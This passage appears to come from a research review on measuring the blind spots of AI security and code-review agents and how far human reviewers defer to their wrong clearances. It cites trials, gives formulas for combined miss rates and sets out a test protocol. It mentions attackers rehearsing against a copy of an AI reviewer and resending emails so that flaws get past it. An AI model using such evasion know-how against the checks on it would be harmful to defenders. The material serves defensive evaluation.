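Canale wrote 16 types of attack before tuning his detection rules and ten afterwards. His complete system, which combined rules, linking software and a language model, detected 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the new types (17%). Much of that gap came from the tuned rules, which run before the language model, but the model can widen it. A small language model that Canale trained without the ten new types wrongly cleared 11% of alerts from familiar attacks and 36% of alerts from unfamiliar ones. Longer training on the same examples cut these figures to 2% and 13%.

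#### Verdicts swayed by how an item is described

Yang and colleagues found a case in Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The description of a code change and a comment in the code both said what a new condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. Nobody had tried to deceive the models, since the programmer presumably believed the description too.

The operator's own instructions can have a similar effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each, and varied only the text around the code. When the instructions stressed that recognising safe code avoids delays, the share of vulnerable functions the models found was on average 25 percentage points lower than with neutral instructions. Stressing the damage from a missed flaw made almost no difference.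 A team that edits its agent's instructions to reduce false alarms could therefore cause the agent to miss more vulnerabilities without noticing.

Models also react differently to the same information. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for vulnerable functions was 28 percentage points lower when told that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe than when told it had marked the code unsafe, while GPT 5.2's was 9 points higher. The share of flagged functions that were actually vulnerable barely changed, which suggests that the wording affected how readily the models flagged code rather than how well they understood it. Shahriar and colleagues tested single functions and limited explanations to ten words, so an agent that can investigate further may be less affected by the wording.

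#### Errors inherited from a trusted tool

Programmers often run software that scans code for known mistakes. Suppose such a scanner runs overnight and reports that the program checks the length of every input. In the morning a programmer accidentally deletes one of the checks, and the review agent reads the now outdated report.

Liu and Gao found that false assurances lower detection in this situation. Their study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits. The false notes all contradicted code that the model had been given. One DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao gave it the separate task of checking each claim, however, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances, so it could usually recognise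 a false assurance but often didn't check the claim during an audit.

Checking the tool's claims separately first, and showing the auditing model which ones had failed, raised the DeepSeek model's detection on new code from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance. Deleting the tool's assurances was not a good fix, because it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true. Liu and Gao wrote the false assurances themselves, and real scanners make other kinds of mistakes, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a particular product.

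### How far a better design helps

Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to build a new system, AIDA. One component plans the searches and proposes a verdict with supporting evidence. A second challenges the verdict after seeing the evidence but not the planner's reasoning. A third makes the decision. The rules for clearing an alert are stricter than before. They require either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing counts as an open question.

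On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best earlier approach missed 91. AIDA flagged 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that belonged to the attack. The earlier approaches gave analysts less work partly because those approaches wrongly cleared attack alerts.

The debate between components probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. In a smaller trial with 54 attack alerts, the planner alone and the full system each caught 50, though the full system raised one false alarm instead of five. Most of the reduction in misses therefore seems to come from how the planner gathers and records evidence. The miss rate also depends on the model. The same design caught 93% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, so a test with one model is weak evidence of how well a product using another would perform.

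AIDA also did well on a second recording, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts, though both recordings come from the same research dataset. A more serious limit is that two kinds of web scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the main test. AIDA missed all three alerts from another kind of attack, service scanning. Three alerts are weak evidence, since an agent that misses only 37% of such alerts would miss all three about one time in twenty. But a reader who saw only the 3.1% average miss rate would not know there might be a problem.

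Canale's simulation shows how a filter can look successful while it discards attacks. His detection software had found 39 of 73 attacks and was raising 32.7 false alarms a day. He then tested two Google language models separately, letting each clear alerts before they reached analysts. False alarms fell by about 90%, to around three a day. But Gemini 4 also cleared every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 17 (44%).

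Either model would have looked good to a team that tracked only its workload. The losses shrank when a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close. The percentages are rough because there were only 39 attacks, and the simulated company had more complete logs and far more attacks than a real one. A real team would have fewer losses in total, but also fewer chances to notice them.

### Random and systematic error

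Suppose two agents each miss 20% of phishing emails. Agent A's errors are random, so it misses any given email one time in five. Agent B's errors are systematic, so it always misses the same fifth of the emails and catches the rest. If each agent reads every email twice and a single flag is enough, agent A's miss rate falls to 4%, while agent B's stays at 20%. A test that runs each email only once can't distinguish the two agents.

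Only systematic errors are blind spots, but attackers can also exploit random errors. An attacker who sends agent A the same email five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one copy through. A second check helps the defender only if the agent runs it on the same copy before clearing it.

Repeated runs often agree even when they are wrong. Canale ran Flash-Lite twice on 169 alerts and got the same verdict both times on every alert, though he had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Gemini 4 still varied under that setting. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed batches of 50 runs on difficult science questions. In 77% of the batches, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Exam questions are unlike emails, and GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a team shouldn't treat consistency as a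 sign of accuracy.

Extra runs help somewhat. Yang and colleagues pooled five independent reviews by one agent and detected about 5 percentage points more bugs, at more than five times the cost. In a test by Tsegai and colleagues, a majority vote over three investigations missed 54.2% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for a single quick pass. The voting agents also investigated in a different way, so the vote itself may not have caused the worse result.

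A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, gives a sense of how much repetition is worth. If N attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they count as about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. This is an average over all items, and for an email in a blind spot, where every attempt fails, any number of attempts is worth one.

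Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test, on average. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) paired 15 models and read their judgements from their internal activity. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the judgements were read with another method.

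How a team combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that knew the answer were sometimes outvoted. Unlike someone taking an exam, a security team can act on a single dissent. In ALERT-BENCH, at least one of the five original approaches flagged 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, while the best single approach flagged 60%. Acting on every flag would also have raised false alarms on 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. All five approaches used the same model, so the gain came from investigating in different ways. All five missed the remaining 26 attack alerts.

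### Measuring the agent's misses

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that 32 of 33 tested flaws got past an AI code reviewer when attackers could rehearse against a copy of it. A team should therefore look for the kind of attack its agent handles worst, which it can do in four steps.

1. **List the attack types.** Past incidents and published catalogues are a good start, but they favour attacks that somebody caught. The causes above suggest others, such as attacks whose evidence sits in a system the agent doesn't search, or that make sense only next to an earlier email. The list should also include some types that nobody used when configuring the agent. For phishing, it could separate fake login pages from emails that merely ask for information. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), which tested detectors on AI-written phishing emails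 of six types, theft of login details was relatively easy to detect and information gathering much harder.

2. **Test each type separately.** The test should use defused items and the agent exactly as the organisation runs it, with the same model, instructions, tools and access to data. It should also include ordinary harmless items, because an agent that flags everything misses nothing. With the model Gemma4 31B, AIDA caught all 54 attack alerts in the smaller trial, but more than a third of its flags were false alarms.

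3. **Repeat the runs.** Five runs per item will usually show whether the agent misses it always, sometimes or never. The team should also try close variants, since an agent can give the same verdict five times and change it when a sentence moves. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks, takes this approach by asking whether a model succeeds on every repeat and every variant, instead of at least once.

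4. **Report the worst type as well as the average.** The report should give the number of different items behind each figure, and list the items that the agent missed every time.

#### Why the average can mislead

Suppose there are 20 equally common attack types, and the agent always catches 19 of them and never catches the last. Its average detection rate is 95%, so an attacker who picks a type at random will fail 95% of the time. An attacker who picks the last type will never be caught. A team still needs the average rate to estimate its everyday losses.

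#### What zero misses proves

A team that tests a type many times and sees no misses can't conclude that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, which is about 3/n unless n is small.

| Different items tested, none missed | Miss rate still possible |
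|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single miss raises the limit to roughly 4.7/n, so one miss in 100 tests is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5%.

The tests have to be independent, which mostly means using different items. Thirty runs of one email show how the agent treats that email, so they count as one item. Thirty copies with the names changed are hardly better. The rule also covers only items like those tested, and an attacker may come up with a variant the team didn't think of.

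Spreading tests over many types weakens the result for each. A team that runs 300 items with no misses can conclude that the average miss rate for that mix is probably below 1%. If the items cover 20 types equally, each type had only 15 tests, and the agent could still be missing up to 18% of any one of them. Showing that the miss rate is probably below 1% for every type would take 6,000 items. Few teams can run that many, so it makes sense to concentrate on the types that would do the most damage and those that the five causes suggest the agent is most likely to miss.

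Small tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. If it misses exactly 10% of every type, and the team tests each of 20 types with ten items, then about three times out of four at least one type will show three or more misses by luck alone. The team should test the worst type again with new items before calling it a blind spot. If the agent misses the new items too, on every run, the weakness is almost certainly real.

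A team that tries several new instructions and keeps the best one also needs fresh items to find out whether it works. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting a tool's notes to the auditing model, and the best one raised detection under false assurances by 18 points. On code they had held back, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance.

Measurements also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. The best detection rate that Yang and colleagues measured rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between models released in February and July 2026. But some newer models that caught more cases overall missed up to 8.9% of cases that the older model had caught. After an upgrade, the team should rerun the cases the older model caught as well as those it missed.

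## Measuring how much reviewers defer

Tests of the agent alone show what it lets through. Whether a human reviewer then catches it depends on how the agent's verdict affects their review. To measure that effect, researchers have people judge the same items with and without the verdict. Most of these experiments come from medicine, but one tested security analysts.

### The phishing trial

Bono asked 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to each classify 25 reported emails as malicious or not, and assigned them at random to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group started with the emails the agent had flagged, saw its verdict on each email, and could read its reasons. The 59 in the "blind" group worked in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted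 the emails.

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected, so he created some. He took malicious emails that the agent had caught, changed the verdict to "not malicious", and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. He also created false "malicious" verdicts for harmless emails. Each analyst's queue had 20 "not malicious" verdicts and five "malicious" ones, with one wrong verdict of each kind. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched their queues exactly.

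| | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful email the agent wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 29 points |
| Misjudged the harmless email the agent wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Passed harmless emails the agent cleared | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Caught harmful emails the agent flagged | 88% | 82% | 6 points (not significant) |

Because each analyst saw one wrong clearance, 46% is about 26 of 56 people, and 17% is about 9 of 52. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Bono's abstract describes the analysts as "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". That is a fair summary of how they treated the emails the agent flagged, but a reader could easily take it to cover the emails the agent cleared too.

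Deference still raised analysts' scores in this experiment. By agreeing with the agent more often, an analyst in the aware group got, on average, about four more correct answers on the 19 harmless cleared emails and 0.29 fewer on the one harmful email. With four points for a correct answer on a malicious email and one for a harmless email, that is an average net gain of nearly three points. As in the queue of 1,000 emails, though, the gain lasts only until an attacker changes the mix of harmful and harmless emails.

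### Why people doubt warnings more than clearances

As with Skitka's volunteers, the likely reason is that a warning is easier to check than a clearance. When the agent flags a suspicious link, the analyst can open the link's screenshot, but to check a clearance, the analyst has to look for anything the agent overlooked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

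The analysts also had good reason to trust clearances more, since Bono had told them that clearances were right more often. Some of the asymmetry may come from analysts using that information sensibly.

The trial is good evidence that analysts miss more attacks after a wrong clearance, but only suggestive evidence that wrong flags sway them less. The 6-point effect of wrong flags wasn't statistically significant, but with groups this size the true effect could be as large as 25 points. A rough test of whether the 29-point effect of wrong clearances is larger gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

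### What the trial leaves open

Each analyst saw only one wrong clearance, so the 46% could mean that about half the analysts accept whatever the agent clears, or that every analyst accepts about half of what it clears. If only some analysts defer, a team could retrain those people, but if they all do, it would have to change the process for everyone.

The artificial errors could bias the result in either direction. The agent had caught all of these emails, so they contained signs of phishing that it could detect, and the control group caught 83% of them. Emails that the agent really misses may lack such signs. Analysts judging alone might then miss far more than 17% of them, so deference could cause fewer additional misses. But the agent's explanation for a real miss would fit the email better than a borrowed one, and might be more convincing.

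The order of the emails is a bigger problem. In the aware group, the wrongly cleared email came somewhere between sixth and last, among 19 harmless ones. In the control group, that email could come anywhere, and the malicious emails were spread throughout. An analyst who has just passed ten harmless emails may be less alert, with or without an agent. The blind group's results could settle this, because that group had the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts. A miss rate of 46%, as in the aware group, would mean that the order caused the extra misses, while 17%, as in the control group, would mean that the verdicts did. Bono uses the blind group to estimate how much of the productivity gain came from sorting the queue, but doesn't report its miss rates in the results or the appendix.

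Bono also works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He uses the 46% figure to support the product's practice of closing cleared emails without a person seeing them, though the figure may look awkward for the company. He excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, and says this doesn't affect the qualitative results.

### Evidence from radiology

Radiologists had the same problem two decades earlier with software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In a British trial with 50 readers, the software's prompts made no significant difference on average, but the trial included few cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases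 with the prompts and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts, and those readers recalled 68%.

The gap was largest where the software had marked nothing. Readers with prompts recalled 21% of those cancers, and readers without prompts recalled 46%. Where the software had marked the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%. Where it had marked the cancer correctly, they were 81% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays left a similar gap for unmarked cancers, with figures of 33% and 54%.

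Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they did not assign readers to the groups at random. The unaided readers may have been more willing to recall patients. They also recalled more of the healthy women, and did no worse on the cancers that the software marked correctly, where its prompts should have helped the other group. This difference between the readers, rather than the software, may therefore explain some of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers.

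Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers searched less thoroughly where the software had marked nothing and were more ready to dismiss doubtful signs there. The software was built only to help readers find abnormalities, and its makers did not intend the absence of a prompt as a diagnosis. But it placed about two prompts on the average case, many of them wrong, so the absence of a prompt could be more informative to a reader than its presence.

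Later studies have addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in random order, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. On the four cancers that the invented results marked as normal, the miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%. The lowest figure came from a version that drew a box around suspicious areas on other X-rays, perhaps because this left the radiologists more attention for the rest. The analysis included only five radiologists. Unlike in Bono's trial, wrong warnings did about as much harm as wrong clearances, raising the false alarm rate from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

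Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a commercial AI system and 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists read the mammograms alone, then again with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, the share of cancers they recalled fell from 81% to 75%, but they also wrongly recalled far fewer healthy women. They withdrew 168 suspicions, 111 correctly and 57 wrongly, and added only six. They withdrew more than they added partly because they had flagged 59% of the mammograms without AI, and so had many suspicions to withdraw.

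A 2026 study in *Radiology* supports the idea that people search less. The test set had 60 mammograms, of which the AI wrongly cleared 14 and wrongly flagged another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared them (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye tracking showed that radiologists also looked less at these cancers.

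These studies are easier to compare by asking what share of the harmful items that people catch alone they lose after a wrong clearance.

| | Caught without AI | Caught after a wrong clearance | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono, phishing emails | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 97% | 67–79% | 18–31% |
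| AuntMinnie, mammograms | 71% | 39% | 45% |

The last column is a rough comparison because the cases and tools differ. In every study, when people saw a wrong clearance, they missed a substantial share of the problems they would otherwise have caught, but still caught a substantial share. Wrong clearances therefore make human review less reliable, but it is still far better than no review.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in the use of AI doesn't fully protect reviewers either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports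 on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors made significantly worse diagnoses. The study had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

AI can still improve screening overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, described in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists. The laboratory studies deliberately include many cases that the AI gets wrong, while ordinary screening has few. The Swedish trial is therefore better evidence of whether an agent helps under normal conditions, but the laboratory studies are closer to a situation where someone keeps sending items that the agent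 misses.

### Evidence from code review

Programmers may assume that any lines an AI code reviewer doesn't comment on are fine. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 defects in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

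ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If ChatGPT and the developers had searched independently, together they should have found around 70%, or somewhat less if they tended to find the same easy defects. Instead, the developers added little to ChatGPT's reviews.

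Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews mostly stayed with the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Those who started from ChatGPT's reviews reported more problems per review (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. They saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

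Many of the planted defects were problems like duplicated code or wrong documentation, and few were security flaws, though two outside developers rated the planted defects as more serious than the other problems in the reviews. ChatGPT also ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current agents, such as the best that Yang and colleagues tested, are much better. A better agent leaves fewer defects in the lines it ignores but gives people more reason to ignore those lines, so it isn't clear whether the effect would shrink or grow.

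### When people trust the agent less

Other research finds much less deference, or even the opposite. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. This is a good reason to distrust figures from online workers, but it doesn't explain away the results for security analysts and radiologists.

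Some people also defer more than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex and attitudes to AI.

Some people trust a machine less than they trust a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. However, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so many of the errors that the second readers corrected were probably false alarms rather than missed cancers.

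Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw. After they chose, the researchers told them that a human had written one of the fixes. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information. The result concerns AI-written code, and people who distrust AI as a programmer may still accept its verdict as a reviewer.

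The most important objection is that people quickly stop trusting an AI they see fail. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) concludes from earlier research that users often hesitate to rely on an AI system after a few conspicuous errors. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 teams in a quiz that revealed the right answer after every round, and found that players gave the AI's answers less weight as they saw it fail more often. If reviewers reacted this way to every missed attack, deference would correct itself.

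But reviewers in a security queue rarely learn the right answer. They do see the agent's false alarms, because they investigate flagged emails and find nothing wrong. They learn of a missed attack only if the damage comes to light and someone traces it back to the cleared email. An attacker who uses a blind spot needs only a few emails to get through, and those emails cause no false alarms. Reviewers tired of false alarms may even start to doubt the agent's flags while still trusting its clearances.

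Occasional spot checks won't reveal much either. In the earlier example, 12 of the 1,000 cleared emails were harmful, including the attacker's ten. A reviewer who opens 20 of the cleared emails at random has only about a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the 12, and must then recognise it as harmful even though the agent cleared it.

The readers in the first group studied by Alberdi and colleagues had this difficulty. The software missed two thirds of the cancers in their test, compared with about a third in the sets they had seen before. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

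### Measuring deference in one's own team

How often reviewers agree with the agent is an almost useless measure of deference. In the original queue of 1,000 emails, the agent judged 996 correctly, so a reviewer who judged every email correctly without help would agree with it 99.6% of the time. A reviewer who approved all of the agent's judgments without reading the emails would agree 100% of the time.

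High use of an agent's output is similarly ambiguous. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. They may have deferred too much, or they may have checked the output, which the researchers had designed to be easy to verify, and found it correct. A controlled experiment could have distinguished these explanations, but was not feasible there.

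A team can run a small experiment of its own:

1. Collect harmful emails that the agent clears, using the tests of its blind spots, and defuse them. Real misses are better than invented ones because the agent's explanation is genuine. If there are too few, the team can reverse the verdict on emails that the agent caught, as Bono did. Add harmless emails that the agent wrongly flags, and many more ordinary emails that it judges correctly.

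2. Divide the emails into two sets with the same mix of attack types and difficulty. Senior staff can probably judge the difficulty. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, six experienced readers estimated how many of their peers would recall each cancer, and their estimates closely tracked the real numbers (a correlation of 0.84).

3. Assign reviewers to two groups at random. One group sees the agent's verdicts on the first set and no verdicts on the second, and the other group does the reverse. The team then has judgements of every email with and without the verdict, and nobody sees the same email twice.

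4. Keep the order, the tools and the time limit the same in both conditions. If the agent's verdicts determine the order, reviewers without verdicts should get that order too. Reviewers may know that the team runs tests, but not which emails are part of one.

5. For the harmful emails that the agent cleared, subtract the reviewers' miss rate without the verdict from their miss rate with it. For the harmless emails that it flagged, do the same with the rate of false alarms. Report the two results separately.

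Harmful emails should be rare in the test, because people become more suspicious when they keep finding them. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists working without AI caught 81% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while the radiologists who originally screened those mammograms had caught 61%. The researchers think the radiologists in the study realised that cancer was unusually common in the set. One solution is to use seeded tests, which are known harmful but defused items placed in the normal queue, and to spread them over several weeks of normal work.

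The experiment also needs enough harmful cleared emails. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each condition is roughly

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two miss rates and d is the difference between them. If reviewers miss 17% without the verdict, as in Bono's control group, the formula gives these numbers:

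| Increase in the miss rate caused by the verdict | Judgements needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 40 |
| 20 points | 80 |
| 10 points | 275 |

Ten reviewers who each judge eight harmful cleared emails with the verdict and eight without it provide 80 judgements per condition. If one email in 20 is a seeded test, each reviewer must review 320 emails, which takes more than five hours at a minute each. These figures are minimums because judgements by the same person, or of the same email, are not fully independent. Using many different emails with a few judgements each is better than using a few emails with many judgements each, since reviewers may find a particular email unusually easy or hard.

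Separate results matter because deference can raise overall accuracy while making attacks easier. In Bono's trial, the aware group judged about 83% of all 25 emails correctly, compared with about 68% for the control group, but it was nearly three times as likely to miss a harmful email that the agent had cleared.

The team needs both miss rates as well as the difference between them. Reviewers who miss 80% of one kind of email without the verdict and 85% with it barely defer, but they are a poor safeguard either way. The team also needs the miss rate with the verdict to calculate the combined miss rate of agent and reviewer.

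For a filter arrangement, the experiment shows how many of the harmful cleared emails reviewers would have caught if they had looked.

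## Calculating the chance that an attack passes both

A team that has measured its agent's misses and its reviewers' deference can combine them to calculate the chance that a harmful item gets past both the agent and the reviewer. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out how to do this for radiologists who use detection software. Their model works just as well for emails. The version here covers only harmful items, and false alarms need a separate calculation.

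### When the agent and the reviewer judge separately

Suppose the agent misses 20% of harmful emails, a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdict misses 17%, and a flag from either one stops the email. If their errors are independent, the emails that the agent misses are no harder for the reviewer than any others, and the chance that both miss is the product of the two miss rates:

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(reviewer misses) = 0.20 × 0.17 = 3.4%

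Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this multiplication to argue that even a mediocre AI system can make a laboratory safer. If a worker misses 20% of hazards and the system misses 30%, only 6% would be missed by both. Radpour adds that the gain depends on the two making different mistakes, and that the most dangerous case is when a person defers to a wrong output.

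The agent's and the human's errors are unlikely to be independent, even when neither sees the other's verdict, because some emails are harder than others for everyone. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same design. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. An email that has fooled the agent is probably harder than average, so it is more likely to fool the human too.

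To allow for this, take each type of email separately, multiply the two miss rates for that type, and average the results according to how common the types are. Here is an example with two equally common types:

| | Agent misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy emails | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Hard emails | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 13% |

Multiplying the two averages would give only 9%. The missing 4 percentage points are the covariance, which measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together from one type to the next:

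P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer find the same emails hard. If the emails that were hard for the agent were easy for the reviewer, and vice versa, 5% of each type would get past both, and the covariance would be minus 4 points.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) provides real figures for this calculation. The study showed 136 people and four AI models photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. Some were real, and six image generators had made the rest. People missed about 35% of the fakes and the models missed about 56%, so if their errors were independent, a person and a model would both miss 19.5%. But the generators that fooled people most also tended to fool the models. Multiplying the two miss rates for each generator and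 then averaging gives 25.5%, and the 6-point difference is the covariance between the miss rates. A forger can choose the hardest generator to detect, for which the figure is 48%.

The participants had no special training, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-5.1. The calculation also assumes independence within each generator, so the calculated chance could still be too low. Even so, a person provided a more independent check than another model would. Whether a person was right about an image correlated only weakly with whether a model was right (0.26 to 0.34), while the models' correlations with each other were 0.66 to 0.84.

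### When the reviewer sees the verdict

In an advisory arrangement the agent's verdict influences the reviewer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe independence as an idealised case in which neither the person nor the AI has seen the other's output. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that radiologists would really form their own opinion before looking at the software's marks, even with instructions to do so. They therefore split the harmful cases into those the machine got right and those it got wrong, and gave the human a separate miss rate for each:

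P(reviewer misses) = P(reviewer misses | agent right) × P(agent right) + P(reviewer misses | agent wrong) × P(agent wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first half of the sum covers harmful emails that the agent flagged but the reviewer accepted anyway. The second half covers those that the agent cleared and the reviewer accepted.

A rearranged version of the formula is often more useful:

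P(reviewer misses) = P(reviewer misses | agent right) + t × P(agent wrong)

Here t is the reviewer's miss rate when the agent is wrong minus the miss rate when it is right. If t is 0, the reviewer does equally well either way, and if t is 1, the reviewer is right exactly when the agent is. The first term is a floor because reviewers would let some attacks through even if the agent correctly flagged every one.

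A large t does not prove deference. Strigini and colleagues point out that the machine and the person may both fail on the harder cases without either influencing the other. A team therefore also needs to know the person's miss rate when they don't see the machine's verdict.

### The three arrangements in the phishing trial

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 12% of the harmful emails it had flagged and 46% of those it had wrongly cleared, compared with 18% and 17% for analysts without verdicts. If the agent misses 20% of harmful emails, the combined miss rates are:

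- **Reviewers see the verdict:** 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 18.8%
- **Reviewers work unaided:** 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 17.8%
- **Filter arrangement:** 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 29.6%

The filter arrangement lets through every attack the agent misses, plus the flagged ones that analysts pass.

The first two figures are almost the same because the verdicts helped analysts with the 80% of harmful emails that the agent flagged, which nearly cancels out the harm from wrong clearances. With these figures, showing the verdict lowers the combined miss rate if the agent misses less than about 17% of attacks, and the filter arrangement has a lower miss rate than unaided review if the agent misses less than about 7%. Both thresholds are uncertain because they depend on the difference between 12% and 18%, which could be due to chance. The unaided figure also assumes that analysts stay as attentive over a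 full queue as they were over 25 emails.

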